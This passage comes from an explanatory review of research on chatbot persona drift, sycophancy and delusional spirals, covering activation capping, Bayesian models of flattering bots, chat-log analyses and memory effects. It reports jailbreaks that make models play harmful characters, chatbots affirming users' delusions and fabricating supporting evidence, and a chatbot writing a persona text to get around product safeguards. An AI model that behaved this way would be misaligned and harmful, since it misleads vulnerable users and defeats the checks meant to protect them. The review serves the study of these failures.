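That figure comes from 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that tell the model to play a character willing to do harm. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so about a quarter to a third would still work after a 60% cut. The researchers also chose the best setting by its results on these same kinds of tests, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new tests.

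For delusional conversations, the evidence for capping consists of case studies. In one, Qwen first hedged about whether it was conscious, but later told a user, whose family was worried about her, that she was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, its replies to the same messages stayed measured. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and encouraged contact with other people. These examples are encouraging, but they don't show how often capping works.

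All three models were also much less capable than frontier models and replied without extended reasoning. Capping may not work equally well throughout a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that steering a model along one direction could have opposite effects at different points in the same conversation (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*). They didn't test the Assistant Axis, but their result is a reason to test capping over hundreds of messages before relying on it.

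### Three explanations of drift

The axis describes how a model's persona shifts but doesn't explain why. Researchers have offered three main explanations: the model may infer from the text which character is speaking, its attention to its instructions may fade, or its training may have made it agreeable. All three can be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| | Inferring the character | Fading attention | Trained agreeableness |
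| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause of drift | Text that suits another character | Growing distance from the instructions | Signs of what the user wants to hear |
| Conversations affected | Those that suggest another character | All long ones | Those in which the user has a preference |
| What would reverse it | Text that suits the Assistant | Repeating the instructions | A change in what the user welcomes |
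| Does it still sound like the Assistant? | Usually not | Depends on the instruction lost | It can |

### Which character is speaking?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, express the first explanation as Bayesian inference. Let c be a character, such as a mystical companion, c′ any alternative to it, and x the conversation so far. Then:

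log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the model's starting preference between c and c′, which training determines and steering can shift. The second is the evidence from the text, which grows as more of the conversation fits the character.

The change should therefore be slow at first and then sudden, so a chatbot could look steady for a long time while the evidence builds up. Suppose the total starts at −6, a probability of about 0.2%, and each exchange adds 0.5. The probability is still only about 5% after six exchanges, but it reaches 50% after 12 and 95% after 18.

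Bigelow and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B. They filled its context with up to 128 yes-or-no answers that matched a persona, such as a psychopath, and measured the probability that the next answer would match too. Their formula, in which each further example counts for a little less than the last, predicted the results closely, with a correlation of 0.98 on data they had not used to fit it. But a list of consistent answers is much clearer evidence than a conversation with Allan Brooks. The close fit also shows only that the model behaves as if it were weighing evidence.

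Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with known answers and found a direction in its internal activations that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. By the end, wrong answers scored higher than right ones along this direction on questions about the chatbot's consciousness, where the researchers counted a denial of subjective experience as right. On unrelated science questions, right answers still scored higher. The order also reversed in a conversation about chakras in which the chatbot ends up calling itself a god, and Gemma's accuracy on questions about that topic fell from 77.8% to zero.

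The most telling test was a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. The ranking swung back and forth as the speaker changed. This fits a change of character better than a lasting change in what the model treated as true, which should not reverse from one message to the next. The ranking barely moved after a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction.

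The study used few conversations and doesn't establish that the direction causes the model's answers, but its results fit well with what Lu and colleagues found. Unlike a request to fix a spreadsheet, philosophical talk about an AI's inner life resembles stories about awakening machines.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe a possible mechanism in *Many Are My Names*. They broke a small Gemma model's activations into thousands of simpler components, called features, and found two that are nearly always active when the model writes a story and usually active when it plays a character. They call the resulting state Immersive Simulation Mode. The stronger feature was active in 4.3% of the default Assistant's replies, but in 23% of its replies when the user expressed stress. In some of these replies, the Assistant became theatrical and added stage directions. Suppressing the features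 restored its normal style.

In multi-turn tests, Gemma entered this state immediately, whereas a small Llama model drifted into it over several turns. These results may not hold for larger models. Lampinen and colleagues found little change in the same 4-billion-parameter Gemma model over a conversation, and much more in larger ones.

### Does attention to the instructions fade?

Li and colleagues' explanation, that attention to the system prompt fades, is plausible for assigned roles, but it can't account for the drift in Lu and colleagues' experiment, because those models had no system prompt. Fading attention should also cause as much drift in coding conversations as in philosophical ones of the same length, but the models drifted less in coding conversations.

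Leins and colleagues tried to keep simulated students in character, and their results are harder to interpret. Repeating the full role description removed only a little over a third of the drift, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character removed 22–27%. If the model had merely lost track of its instructions, repeating them in full might be expected to restore the role almost completely, but each repetition applied only to the next reply and then disappeared from the context. On the fixed schedule, the repetitions covered three of the student's 14 replies, so fading attention could still account for much of the remaining drift.

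Corrections tailored to the behaviour that had slipped worked far better, although they also disappeared after one reply. The instruction's content therefore seems to matter a lot, as well as whether the model had recently received one.

In a chatbot like ChatGPT, fading attention could still remove a safeguard, but something else would have to push the chatbot towards the user.

### Is the chatbot just being agreeable?

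A chatbot trained to please its users could adopt a false belief while keeping its Assistant persona. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* notes that researchers generally attribute sycophancy to training on human feedback. On this account, drift occurs because the conversation gradually reveals what the user wants to hear.

Danilov and colleagues found a feature that makes a model validate the user's emotions. It was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from each of the four characters they tested, but almost never in the stories. The high rate is not surprising, since the users in the dataset always expressed emotions. Still, it suggests that validation is part of the Assistant's normal character, so keeping a model close to the Assistant might not stop it from validating a user too much.

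*Social Priors* (2026) gives another reason to separate a model's stance from its position on the axis. Its fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3 32B had moved away from the Assistant and endorsed claims from the invented worlds in their training data. Capping them along Lu and colleagues' axis did not change those endorsements. But fine-tuning had put the claims into the models' weights, so capping might work better on a stance picked up in conversation, as it did in the case study of the supposed new kind of mind.

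In some SPINE conversations, a model's reasoning trace kept the correct position while its reply gave in, which is also consistent with trained agreeableness. This seems to differ from Lampinen and colleagues' results, in which the model's internal ranking of the answers changed as well. Both could happen in practice. Insistence could change the reply but not the reasoning, while a conversation that invites a new character could also change the internal ranking.

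It is unclear whether giving in to the user has its own direction in the model's activations. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that existing persona vectors control sycophancy about as well as purpose-built ones, while *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable linear direction in the models it tested. If agreeableness depends on several mechanisms, no single measurement will be enough to detect it.

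The order of events in Brooks's transcript suggests that more than one of these processes was at work. ChatGPT praised his mathematics within a day but took 12 days to claim that it was close to sentience. Agreeableness explains the early praise well, while a change of character fits the later claim better. This is only a guess without access to ChatGPT's activations, but if it is right, a monitor that tracked only the Assistant Axis might have missed much of the spiral.

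## Do user and chatbot drive each other to extremes, or does the drift level off?

A delusional spiral is a loop in which the user states a belief, the chatbot affirms it and adds to it, and the user returns with a stronger version. Allan Brooks began by remarking that numbers might change over time, and within ten days he was sending warnings to the US National Security Agency.

Whether a loop like this escalates depends on how much each exchange strengthens or weakens the belief. If every exchange makes a belief 1.1 times as strong, it will be almost seven times as strong after twenty exchanges. If every exchange makes it 0.9 times as strong, only 12% of its original strength will remain. Conviction can't grow forever, because nobody can be more than 100% certain, although the claims can keep getting bigger. Every spiral therefore levels off eventually, but it matters how far from the starting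 point that happens.

### A rational user and a flattering bot

Chandra and colleagues asked whether a spiral requires a gullible user. In their model, published in February 2026, the user reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. She is unsure about one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In the simulation, the vaccines are in fact safe. Each round has four steps:

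1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The bot receives two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each one favours the truth with probability 3/5 and the false view with probability 2/5.
3. The bot reports one of them. With probability π, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make it up. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
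4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the bot picked at random.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. They called a spiral catastrophic if the user ever became at least 99% confident in the false view.

With an impartial bot (π = 0), this almost never happened. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached 50% at π = 1, where the bot's reports no longer depend on the evidence. In that case, the first opinion the user voices makes her more likely to end up on that side but doesn't decide the outcome, contrary to what Chandra and colleagues write. Under the model's rules, she draws a new opinion every round, and she would end up on the side she first voiced about three times in four.

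The researchers also tested a bot that made up evidence just as often, but at random. It caused some catastrophic spirals too, but fewer at every value of π above zero. False information therefore explains only part of the effect, and the rest comes from the bot's replies depending on what the user has just said.

### Can true statements cause a spiral?

Chandra and colleagues then stopped the bot from making anything up, but still let it choose which of its two true headlines to report. Catastrophic spirals became less common than before, though their rate still increased with π.

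The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. A report that favours the false view has a probability of 3/5 if that view is right and 2/5 if it is wrong, so it multiplies the odds of the false view by 1.5. A report that favours the truth divides them by 1.5. If the user starts at even odds and has heard n more reports for the false view than for the truth, the odds of the false view are

1.5ⁿ

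With n = 11 the odds are about 86 to 1, or 98.9%. With n = 12 they are about 130 to 1, or 99.2%, which passes the threshold.

Suppose the user voices the false view every round and the bot is always sycophantic. Both headlines favour the truth in 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% of rounds, so the bot has to report one that does. In the other 64% it reports a headline that favours the false view. Reports favouring the false view therefore gain an average lead of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 a round, and it takes about 43 rounds to build a lead of 12. An impartial bot would move her towards the truth by an average of 0.2 reports a round.

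These figures follow from the paper's settings, but the 43 rounds assume a user who never voices the true view. In the model, she voices it half the time at first, and the bot then supports it just as strongly. When she is 50% confident in each view, reports for the true view outnumber those for the false one by an average of 0.2 a round, the same as with an impartial bot. The average favours the false view only once she is more than about 71% confident in it, which takes three more reports for the false view than for the true one. By the same rules, about 15% of users would eventually reach 99% confidence in the false view, compared with less than 1% of those with an impartial bot.

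So a chatbot that flatters without lying is mainly dangerous to users who already lean toward the wrong view, or who come to lean that way through a short run of bad luck.

### Does it help to know that the bot flatters?

In another version of the model, the user knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts out considering every value of π equally likely, then infers both π and the fact about vaccines from what the bot tells her.

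This protects her well. According to PPC Land, a trade publication that described the paper's charts, the vertical axis ends at 0.015 for informed users and 0.6 for naive ones. But the rate stayed significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. It fell once π reached 0.6, because constant flattery is easy to notice. When the bot could report only true evidence, the rate was above the baseline for π of 0.2 and higher, and the truthful bot misled informed users more often than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical traces.

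A chatbot can still mislead a user who knows it flatters her, because she can't tell which reports it selected to please her. If half of them are honest, she would be wrong to ignore them all. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor selects the evidence.

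Brooks's case fits this part of the model badly. ChatGPT agreed with him in 86% of exchanges, according to Steven Adler's analysis of the transcript, which PPC Land reports is cited in a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general. At that level, an ideal informed user should find the flattery relatively easy to detect. Brooks did become suspicious, but he kept spiralling. Chandra and colleagues present the model as an upper limit on how well people can resist, so his case doesn't refute it. But it means the low rates for informed users are little guide to how well a warning label would work on real users.

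### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is that π never changes, so a bot that flatters in 80% of rounds at the start still does so at the end. The user spirals even though the chatbot doesn't drift, which means that a user's growing delusion is not proof that the chatbot's persona has changed. But the model can't show whether drift would make the spiral worse.

Gallacher has proposed a model in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes with the user's satisfaction, and this speeds up the spiral, according to *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026). The faster spiral follows fairly directly from the assumption that sycophancy depends on satisfaction, and that assumption still needs evidence. Experiments have shown that pressure and personal stories can change a chatbot's stance, but they haven't isolated the effect of a satisfied user's praise.

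Chandra and colleagues' model also has only one claim, which doesn't grow as Brooks's theory did. The simulated user learns about the world only through the bot, whereas Brooks could ask Gemini.

The authors' estimate of π for real chatbots, 50–70%, comes from SycEval, the benchmark that counts every changed answer as sycophancy, so it is probably best to treat the estimate as a rough guess.

### Growing surer without learning anything

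Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, make a milder assumption. Their bot produces examples as if the user's stated hypothesis were true, rather than looking for the most flattering evidence. The user mistakes these examples for independent evidence.

They prove that the average belief across many such users then stays exactly where it was:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

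Here h is a hypothesis, d₀ is what the user knew at the start and d₁ is the bot's example. Chandra and colleagues' numbers can illustrate this. A user who is 60% sure of the false view voices it 60% of the time. The bot's example therefore favours that view with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Her belief rises to 69.2% if the example favours the view and falls to 50% if it doesn't. Her average belief afterwards is 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%, the same as before.

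But each user becomes more certain over time. If a hundred users start at 50%, about fifty will end up nearly certain of the truth and about fifty nearly certain of the falsehood, so a survey that recorded only the average would show no change.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them over three rounds, and GPT-5.1 gave them a new set of numbers each round. The rule was that all three numbers were even. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", a confirming bot might show 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so the participant learns nothing. A disconfirming bot might show 2-8-14, which fits the real rule but not the guess.

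Of the participants who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. So did 14.1% of those shown disconfirming examples, 8.4% of those shown confirming ones and 5.9% of those who used ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which numbers to show. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming bots could be due to chance, but the difference between random numbers and ordinary GPT-5.1 is too large to be chance. Ordinary GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic version did.

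Random examples worked best even though nobody had chosen them to challenge the participant. A chatbot may therefore be useful without contradicting its user, as long as its evidence doesn't depend on what the user has just said. Still, participants had nothing at stake and took a median of 5.4 minutes, so the experiment shows how a false belief can harden but not how it grows into a delusion.

### Who influences whom in real conversations?

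In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the loop in 390,447 messages from the Stanford chat logs of the 19 users. A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not.

The researchers wanted to know how far earlier delusional messages predict later ones. They considered four kinds of influence: the user's on the chatbot, the chatbot's on the user, and each one's on itself. For each kind, a running total z goes up with every delusional message and then shrinks by a fixed proportion at each turn of the speaker under influence. The log-odds that a message endorses a delusion are

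α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where α is the speaker's baseline, z₁ and z₂ are the influences from the other party and from the speaker's own past, and each β is the strength of that influence.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on log-odds | Messages over which it persists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 4 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 9 |
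| User on self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 10 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 17 |

The last column shows the number of messages over which the total influence stayed reliably correlated with its earlier level. This span is much longer than the half-life because new delusional messages keep arriving before the effect of the old ones has faded.

Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots. A user's message lost 78% of its influence at each chatbot turn, so its average effect was the smallest of the four effects. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest on average, and roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

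Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model in which the chatbot echoes the user but has no influence on him. This version predicted the messages clearly worse (χ² = 2988, p < 0.001), which is evidence against the view that chatbots only reflect delusions that would have developed anyway. They acknowledge that this isn't proof, because a message can predict a later one without causing it. An experiment that deliberately drew people into delusions would settle the matter, but it would be unethical.

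The flywheel result needs particular caution. The statistical model includes only whether a user's message endorsed a delusion, not what it asked for. If a user writes "continue with the next formula", the label may be negative, but the reply will probably be delusional again. This would appear in the model as the chatbot influencing itself, even though the user had asked for more. The labelling model's input also included the three previous messages each time, so one delusional message could have made it more likely to flag the next. That might inflate the short-term effects, though it can't easily explain a correlation across 17 messages.

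In the Assistant Axis experiments, the user's latest message predicted a model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. This suggests that a model's earlier replies have little influence on its later ones, whereas the chat logs suggest they have a lot. The two studies measured different things in different models, though, and a chatbot can keep endorsing a theory while its tone changes from one message to the next. Replaying the logs with only the chatbot's earlier endorsements removed would show how much those endorsements actually affect its later replies.

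If it is real, a chatbot's ability to recover from a bad reply matters as much as its ability to avoid one. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing for recovery directly. GPT-5.2 Instant recovered in this way when it apologised to the simulated user Lee for playing along.

The study can't show whether the delusions became more extreme. The labels are yes or no, so "numbers may change over time" and "I can break the world's encryption" would count the same.

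### Yes-men, worried friends and shared delusions

Researchers have compared these spirals to several human relationships, and the transcripts make it possible to test some of the comparisons.

Chandra and colleagues mention the yes-man, who tells a superior what he wants to hear. The term fits their bot well, since the bot has no view of its own and supports whichever side the user has just voiced. It fits real chatbots less well if Mehta and colleagues are right about self-influence, because a yes-man would drop a subject once his boss lost interest.

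Another of their comparisons is co-rumination, in which two adolescent friends keep validating each other's negative thoughts and both become more anxious or depressed. Both friends change, as do the user and chatbot when the chatbot drifts too. But a friend also brings her own troubles to the conversation, while most of a chatbot's information about the user's situation comes from the user.

Mehta and colleagues discuss *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people come to share. The chatbot writes as if it shared the delusion, but in Brooks's case, ChatGPT gave up the theory soon after he began pasting in Gemini's replies. A person who really shared the delusion would probably have held on to it longer.

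Sceptics compare chatbots to radio and television, which have supplied the content of many delusions without necessarily causing them. Mehta and colleagues' results weaken this comparison somewhat. Unlike a television programme, a chatbot's reply changes in response to what a particular user believes.

Chandra and colleagues place their work within research on echo chambers and polarisation, which has shown that rational people can also end up far apart. Neither they nor Mehta and colleagues compare chatbot spirals directly with political radicalisation. The comparison would fit their model poorly, because a recruiter promotes a particular cause, whereas the sycophantic bot favours no particular conclusion. Groups also contain many people who influence one another, which *Teacher Knows It Best* models with a network of users. It reports that outside intervention can bring the group's average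 opinion back from a delusional state.

### A loop can run away and still level off

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, describe the user's belief with an equation from physics. Let H be the log-odds of the delusional view, so that H = 0 means 50%. In the simplest case, where the user has no initial leaning, belief changes at the rate

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

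The first term is the feedback, whose strength a is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. The second term, with strength r, is the user's tendency to return to doubt. The function sinh(H) is almost equal to H when H is small but grows much faster than H when H is large.

Near 50%, the rate is therefore about (a − 2r)H. A slight leaning fades if a is less than 2r and grows if a is greater, until the second term cancels the first. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. At a = 2, even a tiny initial leaning towards the delusion grows, but it stops growing once the user is about 90% confident.

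This model also explains how a belief can resist a lot of evidence and then collapse. Suppose outside evidence adds a steady push against the delusion. In the example above, a push of 0.5 would lower the user's confidence only from 90% to 87%, but a push of 1 would overcome the feedback and swing the user all the way to disbelief. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that good evidence can free a user if it is strong enough. Brooks's experience looks similar, since neither his brother nor the authorities' silence changed his mind, but Gemini's answer quickly did. However, the researchers didn't fit the equation to any conversations, and one similar case is weak support for it.

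They also suggest that users test the chatbot themselves by opening several separate chats, leaning slightly towards a different answer in each, and checking whether the evidence it offers conflicts from one chat to the next. If it does, the chatbot may be following the user rather than the facts.

### Do the models themselves settle down?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift in language models usually reaches an equilibrium. In one task, they told small open-weight models to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone. Over eight turns, the user pushed for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In another, the models played customers with a goal, such as changing a flight.

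At each turn, the researchers compared the test model's probabilities for the next tokens, q, with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, written p:

D = Σ q log(q / p)

D is zero if the two models agree completely. It didn't keep growing but fluctuated around a level specific to each model, about 15.0 for Llama 3.1 70B and 17.5 for the 8B version in the bullet-point task. To estimate the equilibrium, the researchers fitted a line to the change in D from one turn to the next:

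change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above −a/b and rise when it is below, and on average it doesn't change at −a/b. Reminding Llama 3.1 8B of its goal lowered the estimate of −a/b from 20.4 to 17.6.

The practical result is encouraging because a reminder is easy to add. But the evidence for an equilibrium is weaker than it looks. Random noise alone makes b negative, since a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one, and over so few turns noise could hide a slow rise. The reference model also read the same conversation, so if the conversation had pulled both models in the same direction, D would have stayed flat while both drifted.

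Dongre and colleagues measured whether a model keeps to its task, not whether it adopts a user's beliefs. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, by Ko and Geiping, is more relevant to beliefs because it examines stances. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards from many different starting points. Ko and Geiping had language models debate 20 controversial topics with each other for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a vector that represents its meaning and tracked how these vectors changed during the debate.

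When two copies of the same model debated, the paths began close together and then separated, and each model ended up in its own region. The regions were similar when the researchers repeated some of the debates or removed the assigned sides. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least towards its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most. Flattery also spread, with models flattering more when their partner was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5.

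The models also rated their own stance from 1 to 5 after each turn. Without assigned sides, their ratings settled at different levels and didn't simply become more extreme. With assigned sides, the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle, while Grok 4.1 kept its strong position throughout.

This counts against the idea that language models always amplify one another. But it is weaker evidence about delusional spirals, because neither debater was a person who wanted a particular answer. The debates also lasted only twenty turns, and a model that has stopped drifting by then might start again later.

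In longer conversations, chatbots show some return to their normal behaviour, as the sarcastic and cold characters did in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. Lu and colleagues also found that some writing conversations started some way from the Assistant persona and then moved back towards it, unlike most therapy-like and philosophical ones. How much this return helps depends on the chatbot's normal behaviour, and one that normally validates its user could return to flattery.

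The developer's choices affect that default. Jared Moore told Stanford University (2026) that chatbots have no way to "tap the brakes" on a spiralling conversation. His claim fits GPT-4o's replies to Lee, but not those of GPT-5.2 Instant or Claude Opus 4.5.

Levelling off isn't always reassuring either, because a conversation can settle very far from where a helpful assistant would normally be. Ko and Geiping recount an example that Anthropic published in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then settled into an exchange of symbols with hardly any words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly intensified version of the other's positive tone, so a small bias built up over many turns.

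Nobody has shown where a chatbot's behaviour settles in a conversation as long as Brooks's. DelusionEval fitted a regression in which every 100 extra messages have the same effect, so it can't show whether the rise in GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour was slowing down. Plotting the same replies at many more history lengths, up to several thousand messages, would show whether there is a plateau and how high it is.

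## Does the drift end when the conversation ends?

The drift ends with the conversation if no memories are stored, because a new chat starts from the same weights and an empty context. If the invented earthquake enthusiast sent his opening message again in a new chat, the chatbot would tend to be as cautious as it was the first time.

But he probably wouldn't send the same message. Once a chatbot had called his formula a breakthrough, he might ask which journal should publish it, so the new chat would start from that claim. Allan Brooks's first question to Gemini had a similar problem. Gemini had none of his ChatGPT history, but it replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if his theory were viable.

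*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) asked models therapy-style questions about themselves, either in one continuous chat or in a fresh chat each time, and counted the emotional motifs in their answers. The fresh chats produced 75.2% as many motifs as the continuous ones, but motifs became more frequent over the continuous chats and less frequent across the fresh ones. A reset can therefore stop a build-up, but a leading question may get much the same answer from a model with no history.

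### How drift reaches the next chat

A new chat often starts with text already in its context. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how memory features in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually work. Software extracts short statements about the user from past conversations and adds them to the system prompt of later ones.

Software can also search old chats and insert passages that seem relevant into a new one. It likewise inserts custom instructions, which a user writes once, into every new chat.

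A saved memory can carry the chatbot's stance into the next chat without mentioning the chatbot. The note "User is testing a formula for predicting earthquakes" would do little harm. But if the software saves "User has made a breakthrough in earthquake prediction", the next chat starts with the chatbot's unsupported verdict recorded as a fact about the user.

Some users carry the persona into new chats themselves. Moore and colleagues summarise one of the Stanford chat logs, in which a user who engaged in repeated sexual role-play with a chatbot asked it for a text that would preserve its personality despite the product's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, which the user pasted into several new chats and kept revising. The chatbot claimed that the text had produced "emergent behavior".

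That claim is poor evidence, because a model given a description of a character will often play it. The revisions matter more, because a user who keeps the versions that bring the character back and discards the rest will end up with a text that does this reliably. Deleting the chatbot's memories would not remove that text, and if the user posts it online, it could also end up in training data. Strictly speaking, pasting in a persona is a request, so the new chat hasn't drifted, but it starts roughly where the old one ended.

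### What stored beliefs do to a new chat

*PersistBench* includes 200 tests of sycophancy caused by memory. Each gives the model 4 to 16 memories about an invented user, followed by a question that calls for an objective answer and doesn't hint at the one the user wants. The memories might record an opinion, a self-image or a claim to expertise. The tested model answers three times, and another language model scores each answer from 1 to 5 for how much the memories distorted it. The tested model fails if any answer scores 3 or more.

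The median failure rate among 18 models was 97.8%. A separate set of 100 tests measured how often models failed to use helpful memories.

| Model | Sycophancy tests failed (%) | Helpful-memory tests failed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 4.0 |
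| Grok 4 | 100.0 | 5.0 |

The three-answer rule makes these rates look worse than a user's experience of a single reply. If each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in three is

1 − (1 − p)³

If p is 50%, this gives 87.5%, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's 59% corresponds to a p of about 26%. The real rates per answer are somewhat higher if some questions are harder than others, but they can't exceed the figures in the table.

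Pulipaka and colleagues also searched for difficult cases, using an algorithm that varied the memories and questions and favoured combinations that made three models fail. They then tested the best candidates on three more models. Because the cases were selected this way, the results don't measure how often memory distorts ordinary chats. But failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, which shows that stored beliefs can distort replies. Earlier conversation on an unrelated subject did little to weaken the effect.

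It is hard to filter out the memories that cause sycophancy without losing the useful ones. One filter included only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question. Its strictest setting cut the average sycophancy failure rate from 88% to 14%, but raised the rate of failure to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Having a language model choose the relevant memories left sycophancy almost unchanged, probably because the belief that distorts an answer is usually relevant to the question. For example, a memory that the user has discovered an earthquake formula is highly relevant when he asks about earthquakes.

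*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in simulated relationships of 10 to 50 sessions. Models that personalised heavily resisted drift poorly, while more factually grounded models missed legitimate changes in the user's beliefs. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

*PersistBench* supplies the memories ready-made, so these results don't show how often a drifted conversation leaves a harmful memory. Jain and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by giving models profiles drawn from students' real chats. Several models became more agreeable, but the students had no delusional spirals to carry over.

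### Does compaction reset the persona?

Compaction replaces most of the text that might have caused the drift with a summary, so it could work as an accidental reset.

*ContextEcho*, by Xianzhong Ding and colleagues, tests this on real sessions with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. In these sessions, a model edits files and runs programs, often taking many steps per user message. At various points, the researchers copied the context and used the copy to ask the model a personal question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy, so the original session was unaffected.

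For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual Assistant style. An answer that disclaimed any personal preference scored high, and one that simply chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant" scored 0. The measure of drift is

Δ = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

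Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83.

The researchers tested 23 models from 10 organisations on one session of 1,242 turns and 9,643 steps. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. Among the 22 models tested at 12 points in the session, it ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Haiku 4.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B. Neither the company nor the use of extended reasoning predicted the size of the gap. Among models added in September 2026, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

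A small gap can mean that the Assistant persona is stable or that the model's score was already low. Llama 3.3 70B was stable, scoring 2.62 after filler and 2.65 after the session. Claude Opus 4.1 also had almost no gap, but it scored only 0.88 after filler. It was already stating preferences freely, so its score had little room to fall. Ding and colleagues call Opus 4.1's stability the most pressing open question about their results, and I suspect its low score after filler explains much of that stability.

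The shift also came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same level by step 25. Across 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. This looks more like a quick response to the kind of text in the context than a gradual change. However, most of these measurements used a fixed-size window of text, so the later checkpoints did not contain a longer history. A rerun with complete histories found an overall change of 0.01, but the confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.18, so the rerun could have missed a moderate rise or fall.

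Compaction made little difference. In the main session, the gaps of four Claude models grew after it about as often as they shrank. Across 169 compactions in the larger collection, Claude Sonnet 5's gap changed by an average of −0.03 (interval −0.074 to 0.019). Its average gap was about 0.165, so a complete reset would have lowered it much more. A partial reset is still possible, because the interval includes a drop of 0.074, nearly half the average gap.

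Sonnet 5 was also a poor choice for this test because it hardly drifted. Five models acted as judges, and they disagreed about whether its average gap was positive. Compaction therefore had little or no drift to remove, so the larger test would be worth repeating on Opus 5.

Another result may explain why compaction doesn't help much. Shuffled sessions and unrelated coding sessions shifted the models' answers about as much as the real history did. If any coding work has this effect, a summary of coding work followed by more coding probably will too.

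The wording of the summary could matter a great deal in a delusional conversation, because a summary that records a "discovery" as settled would keep the conclusion and drop the early doubts. The closest evidence is *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tested ways of preparing a model before it replies to a simulated deluded user. Models confirmed delusions somewhat more when they first received a summary, possibly because the summary repeated the delusional content in the system prompt. The study doesn't present that difference as a firm finding, and it didn't test compaction itself.

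### Can a persona shift without approval?

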